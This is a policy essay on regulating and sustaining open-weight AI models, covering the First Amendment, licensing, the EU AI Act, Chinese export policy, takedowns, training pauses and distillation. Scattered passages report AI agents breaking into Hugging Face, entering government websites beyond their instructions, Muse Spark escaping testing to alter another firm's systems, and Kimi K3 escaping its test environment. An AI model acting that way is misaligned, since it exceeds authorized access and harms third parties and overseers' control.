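*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues against such a right on the grounds that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as pure speech themselves, though it admits that this is contestable. A court that agreed with the essay would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to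 show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they also treat limits on open release as a form of prior restraint.

Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about whether the weights file itself is speech. A word processor's compiled program does not become speech just because someone uses it to write a novel. Still, researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, and a court could find that this makes the weights partly expressive. It might then follow *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court treated a DVD-decryption program as speech but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted what the program did.

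On that reasoning, a limit on models that can break into company networks would have a fair chance of being upheld, but a limit on models that repeat Chinese government positions would probably fail because it would target ideas.

### What a license to publish would involve

Congress could require developers to get permission before they publish a frontier model. The law would need a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training or a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. The developer of a model above the threshold would give its weights to a government tester such as CAISI, which would remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for misuse and compare it with the open models already available. The agency would then approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

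A law requiring approval of AI models would also need a rule for derivatives. Hugging Face holds about two million models, and no agency could examine each fine-tuned copy. The law could exempt small modifications of approved models, but it would still have to cover fine-tuning that restores a dangerous ability, which can be done cheaply.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that such protections require a censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place and carry the burden of proof there. For weights, this would mean a fixed deadline, published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a prompt hearing.

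The best reason to require a license to release a model is that nobody can take a release back. Today each developer judges its own model, and a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one. A license requirement would hold both to the same test. It would also let an agency look at a series of releases together, which no single developer has much reason to do.

The first objection concerns who would hold the power. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with his order. An official with discretion over every release could favor friendly companies or punish critics. The official would also have reason to be overcautious, because the public would blame the agency for a disaster but hardly notice if a useful model never came out. Lawyers and tests would also take up a larger share of a university's budget than of Google's.

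The license would bind only developers under the country's jurisdiction. A 30-day review would last about a third as long as the 93-day lag between the best open and closed models in early December. If American developers waited and Chinese ones didn't, the delay would extend the lead Chinese open models already have.

An essay on Just Security proposes a middle option between unrestricted release and export controls, which it describes as likely to be easy to evade. Policymakers would assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release. A licensing system could work this way if the agency could order a staged release or hosted access, instead of only approving or refusing release. Its value would still depend on the quality of the tests, which can miss an ability that someone discovers a month later.

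### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU and reduces those duties for some open releases. It doesn't require permission to publish weights.

The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also have a representative there. If the model qualifies as free and open-source, the provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary, but not the documentation, the information for other companies or the representative.

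To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. They allow licenses to require credit to the developer and, in some cases, to include narrow safety restrictions. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses should therefore qualify. Llama 4's user cap and MiniMax M2.7's noncommercial terms disqualify them, and Kimi K3's rule for large hosts probably does the same. The EU test requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because developers don't have to release enough information about the data to rebuild the model.

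The exemption disappears if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
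| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No |

Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained the much smaller Scout on more than twice that many, so K3 is probably above the threshold.

The table also shows the weakness of a threshold based on training compute. DeepSeek's base model was trained with less than a tenth as many operations as the largest Llama 3.1, yet R1, which was built on it, did more to change opinion of open models. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it doesn't pose one.

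A provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. These duties don't forbid publishing the weights. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model, which could close the official download page but wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

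#### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another billion tokens, for example, would take about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/5,000 of the threshold.

Cursor said that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Kimi, the model it was built on. Cursor's own share was therefore three times the original, or nine times the limit. If Cursor offers such a model in Europe, it should count as the provider. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only what it changed.

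The amount of computing used is a poor guide to danger here too. Someone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars and stay far below the computing limit, although other laws may apply to what they do with the modified model.

Some developers exclude Europe from their licenses, as Meta does for Llama 4. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider, so it risks taking on the developer's duties as well as breaking the license.

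The Act has separate rules for uses of AI that it calls high-risk. These rules apply to an insurer that uses a model to set life insurance premiums, whatever the model's license. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay these rules but leave the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged.

### What Beijing has decided

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. Webster concludes from the whole speech that Beijing supports both openness and security, and hasn't decided how to balance them. The next of Xi's four points called for security and controllability, and he closed with a warning about loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 national plan,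 which predates the debate over language model weights.

Open release has benefited China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and staff to Chinese start-ups, and undercutting American companies' prices. The government could stop such releases, formally or informally, and Webster infers that officials didn't find the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

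He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. People in China go through several identity checks to get online, the models' weights contain some political censorship, and the hardware for the strongest models can cost millions of dollars. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China may find open models too dangerous to release as their hacking and biological risks approach those of Anthropic's Mythos.

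In July, Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on AI technology, including open weights (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). China could impose them through its existing list of technologies that need permission to be exported. It added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. But on November 4 Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British testers found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. If Beijing has a limit, it is evidently above that level of hacking ability or based on something else.

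A Chinese limit would be hard for Chinese companies to evade, since their staff and offices are within the government's reach. It would mostly hurt foreign users, who would have no say in the decision.

### Download sites and clouds

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still try to remove them from the sites that host them. Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order could force it to take a model down. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that takedowns matter more than critics admit, because even bad actors usually need a download site or a rented server.

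Hugging Face can easily remove a banned model's page, but finding every copy and derivative of the model is hard. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Many derivatives on Hugging Face have missing or wrong labels, and a file's hash changes when somebody quantizes it, so the site would have to compare the weights themselves. A cautious site would delete harmless models along with the banned ones.

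People could also get the files elsewhere, as they did after LLaMA leaked in 2023. At 100 megabits a second, Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about a day and a half to download, and a 5 GB model about seven minutes. An order targeting download sites would deter casual users but do little to stop a determined group.

Orders to cloud companies work better for the largest models, because most people have to rent the hardware to run them. A government could forbid these companies to offer a banned model or require them to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

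A cloud company that rents out bare servers doesn't normally know which weights its customers load, so it would have to look to enforce a ban on particular models. That would undo much of the privacy that a law firm or hospital wants from running its own model. Sealed hardware is designed to prevent this kind of inspection. Customers could also evade the ban by using a cloud in another country or a stolen account.

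### Business users and the July proposals

In the summer of 2026, the US campaign against Chinese models consisted mostly of threats against the companies that make them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the argument that followed in Silicon Valley over banning such models.

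An Entity List designation restricts what suppliers can send to Moonshot, but it doesn't by itself forbid Americans to download Moonshot's weights. Financial sanctions would go further and could stop American clouds from paying Moonshot for a license. A ban on using the weights would need another legal basis. The president's emergency economic powers have an exception for "informational materials". Judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a company could raise the same defense for weights that are free to download.

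Companies with a stake in open models pushed back, including in the letter Microsoft and others signed that month. MacCarthy credits a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association with helping to keep open weights out of the August review. By early December, there appeared to be no general ban on Chinese weights, and the clearest action had targeted access to chips and computing.

Doubt that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance also weakened the case for punishing Moonshot. Uren quotes Dean Ball expressing this doubt, even though he works at OpenAI, which has every reason to complain. Even if Moonshot did copy American models, that would be a grievance about property and wouldn't show that the weights are dangerous to use.

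A ban on business use would be easy to enforce against a company with auditors and a legal department. Amodei and the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, object that such companies aren't the ones likely to misuse a model. The ban would also harm lawful users. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but they refused to help because they couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model's agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending any evidence outside the company.

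At June prices, having to use Fable 5 instead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro would cost the insurance company from the earlier example about $209,000 more over 250 working days. An American open model would reduce the extra cost if it did the work well enough.

A government has a stronger case for limiting which models it uses in its own sensitive systems than for telling private companies what to run. It can refuse to use a Chinese model there, as any customer can.

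### Private copies

Governments have almost no control over a copy of a model on a private computer. The police can find it only if they already have a reason to search the machine, and a government that wanted to find all copies would have to inspect everybody's files. A law can still add a penalty when somebody is caught for another reason.

In February 2025 Britain's government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. This narrow ban is defensible because such tools have almost no lawful use. A ban on possessing Kimi K3 would criminalize thousands of programmers for keeping a file that most of them use to write code, and it would need exceptions for safety researchers.

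MacCarthy rejects the claim that bans are useless because outlaws will ignore them, and compares weights to guns. His other example, child pornography, is a closer comparison because, unlike guns, the files can be copied for free. Laws against it haven't eliminated the files, but they have driven them off ordinary websites, and a ban on a dangerous model might make it similarly unattractive to most people. That would help against careless users and petty criminals, but it wouldn't be enough if one capable group could use the model to start a pandemic.

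### Where the users would go

Opponents of restriction argue that it pushes users to worse alternatives. Just Security's essay on technological power says that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and will build on whichever open models they can get. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing theirs, these users would turn to Chinese models, giving Chinese developers the influence over standards and security. In the United States, a ban on popular weights could move some users from hosts that keep logs and answer to courts to private servers that nobody supervises.

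This is a good argument against forbidding American developers to publish, given that Chinese models already lead in downloads. It is weaker against requiring tests before release, because a model that passes is delayed by only a few weeks, which gives users little reason to go elsewhere.

MacCarthy would test open and closed models alike. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he argues that it would make no sense to exempt that version from testing for that reason. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

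Some critics call such tests pointless for open weights because users can remove the safeguards that the testers approved. MacCarthy answers that users can also get around closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. That understates the difference, since a closed model's provider can still shut down a user's account. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base the decision on that result.

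Chinese developers remain hard to regulate. MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass the tests before entering the American market. A developer that gives its weights away under the MIT license would lose little by being excluded. Moonshot has more to lose because it is moving toward paid licenses and now wants a share of what American cloud providers earn from Kimi. This gives the US government some leverage it lacked before.

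He also hoped that talks between the United States and China could begin with narrow technical risks. But in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Without an agreement, a Chinese model that failed an American test could still appear on a Chinese download site the same day, and the United States could act only against hosts and businesses within its reach.

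## What would continue if frontier developers scaled back

The supply of new open-weight models could shrink even if no government acted. Developers could stop publishing weights, pause training stronger models, or run out of money and close services. People would still have the copies they already hold, but the effects on everyone else would depend on which of these happened.

| What developers do | What keeps working | What declines | What could replace it |
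|---|---|---|---|
| Stop publishing weights | Downloaded copies and the hosts that run them | Open models' standing against closed ones | Other publishers, public projects, new derivatives |
| Pause frontier training | Hosted and downloaded models | The closed models' lead, if open developers carry on | Better software around existing models |
| Cut services for lack of money | Downloaded copies, if somebody pays for the hardware | Free and cheap hosted access, older closed models | Buyers of the closed weights, hosts of open ones |

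### If developers stopped publishing weights

Meta has already partly withdrawn from open releases. It published its strongest Llama models for years, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It still publishes smaller models, such as Muse Glimmer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives Muse Glimmer as an example of a model that fits on a personal device. Publishing only smaller models lets a company keep some goodwill among programmers while selling its best work, and other companies could easily do the same.

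In May 2026, *Open weights are quietly closing up* argued that people could no longer take competitive open models for granted. Moonshot, Z.AI and Amazon have since published stronger models, so the warning looks premature, although several licenses have become stricter. Chinese restrictions could still prove it right. In July, CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included a ban on public release. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from its long support for open weights.

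The loss from such a shift depends on how good the best remaining publisher is. If every American developer stopped, Moonshot could keep improving Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would still be the strongest open-weight model. If every Chinese developer stopped, Amazon's Ergo would be the best open-weight model that still had a successor coming. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi on December 3. Improving at the frontier's pace, Amazon would need about that long to reach Kimi's present level, and open models would then trail the frontier by about six months instead of three.

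If all the commercial publishers stopped, the existing Kimi models would probably remain the best open weights for years. Programmers could keep fine-tuning them, but nobody would supply a stronger base model. Governments would notice early because many of their AI projects build on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and 4 do both. The 23 that use existing models would have to keep building on an aging base or pay for the expensive first stage of training themselves.

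The decline could also be slower, with developers still publishing but falling further behind. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. That hasn't happened on the index Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by a week less at its release in November 2026 than the largest Llama 3.1 did at its release in July 2024.

### If frontier training slowed or paused

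In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for an immediate pause. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists staff of Meta and Thinking Machines Lab among the signatories, and both companies publish model weights.

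OpenAI had already stopped some training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused because of early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. For two weeks, it had halted reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success) on the models it was about to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

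In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after its agents went beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*). On November 30 OpenAI said the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

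Anthropic announced its own delay the same day, moving pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training on general text, from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the protection of its weights against theft. Yicai reports that the company will wait longer if it still falls short of its standard in January. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, though an employee who knew the announcement was empty could expose it.

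None of these pauses took an existing model away from customers. Anthropic's current models, for example, remain available during its delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pausing one stage also didn't stop all progress, since a company can still improve a finished model with further training or better tools. For someone running a model locally, a longer pause would mostly mean that the closed alternatives stopped improving for a while.

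### If the money ran out

Anthropic isn't about to run short of money. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But a company that spends heavily on new models needs investors to keep funding it, and they can lose interest.

A developer in financial trouble would have reason to cut training first, because a new model needs billions of dollars before it earns anything, while a finished one is worth hosting as long as customers pay more than the chips and electricity cost. Free accounts and little-used older models would probably go next. If the company failed, its creditors would have little reason to publish the weights, but they could sell them to a cloud company, which might restart the service at a different price. Anthropic promised in 2025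 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't bind a buyer or oblige Anthropic to keep serving the models.

The open-weight field has already been through a smaller crisis. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, was short of cash in early 2024, and its chief executive resigned. Copies of Stable Diffusion that people had downloaded kept working throughout. Several researchers behind the model left and founded Black Forest Labs, which published its own image models that August. New investors rescued Stability AI.

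A collapse across the whole industry would be harder to recover from, because the same investors finance both open and closed developers. But companies that had bought too many chips would rent or sell them cheaply. Kimi K3 needs a server with at least eight chips. At $4 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs about $280,000 a year to run continuously. At half that price, a group of hospitals or universities might share one.

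### How a frozen model ages

Given the same software, settings and prompts, a model downloaded in 2026 will summarize a letter as well in 2036 as it does now, but its information will be out of date. A model with no training text from after mid-2026 has no information about a drug approved in 2028 or a law amended in 2029, and may confidently state the old rule. Programming help goes out of date fastest, because the libraries programmers use change several times a year.

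The software around the model ages too. In August 2023 llama.cpp switched to the GGUF format and stopped reading its older files, so users had to convert them or keep an old version of the program. Most AI programs need Nvidia's CUDA software to use its chips, and CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped support for three older generations of them, including the V100 from 2017. Users can avoid this by storing the drivers along with the program and settings, for as long as suitable hardware lasts, but the old system will accumulate known security flaws, so it shouldn't be connected to the internet.

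Chips also fail. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a server with eight chips has about an even chance of at least one such fault within a year. Running a model strains chips less than training one, and technicians can fix many faults, but an organization that depends on a frozen model still needs spare parts or somewhere else to run it.

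Attackers gain the most from a model that never changes. They can download the same weights and search for as long as they like for hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Instructions that work on one copy are likely to work on others until the owners of those copies change the model or limit what it can do.

#### What users can restore

Search tools make up for much of a model's outdated training data. The model reads a current page at run time and answers from that, just as the models trained on filtered biology data did when researchers supplied the missing text. This works well for a single new rule, but less well when a subject has changed so much that the model can't produce the right search terms, or when much of what it learned about a programming language is out of date.

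Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model a new form, tone or procedure, but it's a poor way to add many facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly and, as they learned them, made up more answers to other questions. A more thorough method is to resume pretraining on recent text, then repeat the training that makes the model a useful assistant.

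The computing for this is surprisingly cheap. Training Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of recent text would take

6 × 104 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 4,800 chip-hours, or $19,000, at the efficiency and chip price used earlier for reversing a data filter. The actual cost would be several times higher, because training a model this large requires many connected chips and people who know how to keep it from losing old skills. It would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new model.

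Better surrounding software can also make an old model more capable, for example by having it check its own work, try a problem several times or divide a long task into steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed such additions and found that most improved benchmark results as much as training with five times the compute would have. Some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Anyone, including criminals, can apply these additions to downloaded weights, so a model can become more dangerous after its release.

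An insurer could keep using a frozen model for routine letters for many years, but it would have more trouble using the model to detect fraud, since the fraudsters would be using newer ones.

### Who pays for open models

Most publishers of open weights sell something that becomes more valuable when models are free. Nvidia sells chips, Alibaba and Amazon rent out servers, and Meta earns its money from advertising, so none of them has to charge for the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's earlier telecom business. In its account, a company gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and profits from the customer's dependence. This strategy suits cloud companies better than small laboratories, and their customers are less dependent than Huawei's because they can move the same weights to another host.

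Start-ups have a less secure reason to publish. A popular open model brings them investors and the use of other companies' servers, but not much income. According to State of AI, Reflection AI raised $2 billion from Nvidia and others at an $8 billion valuation in October 2025 by presenting itself as America's open frontier lab. Eventually those investors will want revenue. Moonshot, for example, is trying to earn it without closing its Kimi model, by demanding a share of what hosts make from it.

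Each kind of funding would survive a different shock. Cloud companies might keep publishing models if AI start-ups' valuations fell, but would have less reason to if customers moved to rivals' servers. Start-ups could continue if one large company stopped releasing its models openly, since they'd have less competition, but they'd suffer most if investors withdrew. Public projects depend on neither customers nor investors, but their budgets are much smaller. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million over five years to an open-model project led by the Allen Institute for AI, less than 1/500 of what Anthropic raised in its stock market debut.

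### Public and distributed training

Public and nonprofit developers can already train useful models from scratch. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center published Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters. In November 2025, the Allen Institute published Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion. Both come with their data and code, so another institution could continue the work if the original team lost its funding.

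The table compares them with other models, using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, a leading closed model from July 2025.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
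| Olmo 3, largest version | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/150 |
| Consilience (Nous Research), as planned | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/100 |
| Apertus, largest version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/80 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1/13 |

Training Apertus took about twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a far more capable reasoning model. So a shortage of chips explains only part of the gap between public projects and companies. Architecture, data and the later stages of training also matter, and a public project could improve at those by hiring people the companies had laid off.

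Prime Intellect and Nous Research are trying to train models on chips in many places instead of in one large data center. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each chip computes a correction to the model's weights at every step, and all the chips exchange corrections before they continue. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each, one exchange is about 40 GB, which would take over five minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

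INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, reduced this by letting each site work alone for 100 steps. The sites then compared how far their weights had moved and updated the shared version:

new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × average of (*θ* − *θ*ᵢ)

Here *θ* is the shared set of weights, *θ*ᵢ is site *i*'s version after its 100 steps, and *η* sets the size of the update. The actual method also carries over some of the previous update's direction. Prime Intellect rounded the differences to 8 bits, which made each exchange four times smaller. The sites also made 100 times fewer exchanges, so total traffic fell by a factor of 400.

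The method does more to solve the communication problem than the shortage of chips. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100 chips at a time, while a training run on Grok 4's scale would need about 160,000 of them for 100 days at the efficiency assumed above. In the simplest version of the method, each site must also hold a full copy of the model, which excludes most volunteers once the model gets large. The organizers also have to detect faulty or malicious contributions.

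A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's is more realistic. It would need roughly 1,100 chips for 100 days and cost about $10 million at $4 per chip-hour, excluding failed experiments and salaries. Several universities could manage that together. They would get a strong general model, though one well short of the 2026 frontier.

For now, these start-ups also rely on the commercial publishers they might have to replace. Prime Intellect built its November 2025 model, INTELLECT-3, on a Z.AI base model and trained it in one cluster. Nous built the largest Hermes 4 on Llama 3.1. If the commercial publishers stopped releasing models, both start-ups could keep building on existing base models, but they would no longer get better ones for free.

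### What open models take from closed ones

Distillation gives open developers another source of improvement. Somebody sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. When the teacher's weights are available, the student can learn from the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. A closed service usually returns only text, so the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

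−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ given the question and the answer so far)

where *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the student gave it. This is ordinary fine-tuning with another model as the author of the examples. A developer can also use the teacher to write exercises or grade the student's attempts.

DeepSeek showed how much distillation can help by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on a well-known mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, that model scored 47.0%. The smaller model could learn from examples a way of reasoning that had been expensive to discover.

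Training a student model on a teacher model's answers has limits. The student needs a strong base, and copying answers may teach it the teacher's style better than the teacher's knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic also hide or summarize most of their models' reasoning, which makes their answers less useful as examples than R1's. And the student can't learn to solve problems from the teacher's answers if the teacher gets those problems wrong.

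#### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text in a pretraining run of 15 trillion. But 16 million exchanges is also 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1. These figures don't measure how much the three companies' models improved, and they suggest very different degrees of dependence.

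The argument returned in July with the White House's accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3. Willison (2026) noted that Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" in the same post in which he denied wanting to ban open weights. Anthropic argues that distillation lets companies in countries under chip controls obtain abilities they would otherwise need more chips to develop. Critics answer that the closed developers trained on other people's writing, often without permission, and are badly placed to object when others train on their models' output. Both points can be true, since the criticism is about fairness and doesn't affect whether distillation weakens the chip controls.

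It is hard for a provider to stop a company from collecting its model's answers. The provider can block suspicious accounts, but the company can spread its questions over thousands of other accounts or buy access through resellers. It can also gather answers that ordinary users have posted online.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks stronger defenses have already made Chinese developers fall behind. Raschka's figures don't support this so far, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags of any landmark open model at release. But its developers may have gathered their data before the defenses improved, so the effect could appear in the next generation.

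### How fast a pause would close the gap

Suppose open models are three months behind and every closed developer stops improving its models on the same day. In this simplified illustration, one month of progress is the amount the frontier gained each month before the stop. Open developers had been keeping pace, so they also gained one month of progress each month.

If open-weight developers keep making one month of progress per month without any help from closed models, they catch up in three months. If half their progress came from distillation and that half stops at once, for example because the closed developers also block it, they make only half a month of progress per month and catch up in six months.

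The likeliest case lies between these. The closed models would stay on sale during a pause, so open developers could still learn from them, but there'd be less to learn as the gap narrowed. If the gap is *g* months and the contribution from distillation shrinks in proportion to it, open developers gain

½ + ½ × (*g* ÷ 3) months per month

The gap after *t* months is then 6*e*^(−*t*/6) − 3, which reaches zero at *t* = 6 ln 2, or about 4.2 months. After that, open developers have nobody ahead of them to copy and continue at half speed.

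| Length of the pause | No dependence on distillation | Distillation fades with the gap | Distillation stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 months behind | 1.8 months behind | 2.3 months behind |
| 3 months | Level | 0.6 months behind | 1.5 months behind |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | 0.9 months ahead | Level |

The calculation leaves out several factors. Anthropic's six-week delay won't close half the gap, because OpenAI and Google can still advance the frontier. Closed developers may also have finished stronger models that they could release during a training pause. Open developers benefit from knowing which approaches worked for the leaders, even when they don't copy answers from the leaders' models, so they might slow down more than the left-hand column assumes. The starting lag may be longer than three months. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6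 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and open models trailed by eight to ten months on private tests. With a nine-month lag, the same three assumptions give 9, 12.5 and 18 months.

#### A pause that leaves open developers out

If the closed developers alone paused, an open-weight model that anyone could download would become the strongest in the world within a few months to a year and a half, by any of these figures. The closed developers would then have to resume or accept a frontier they could not control.

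The months before open models catch up could still be useful. A pause doesn't make open models improve faster, and it slows them down if they depend on distillation. Defenders would lose part of their head start over attackers, but they would have longer to repair software using the best closed models. That is a reasonable trade for a company that needs six weeks to secure its weights, but the extra time wouldn't be enough for research that takes years.

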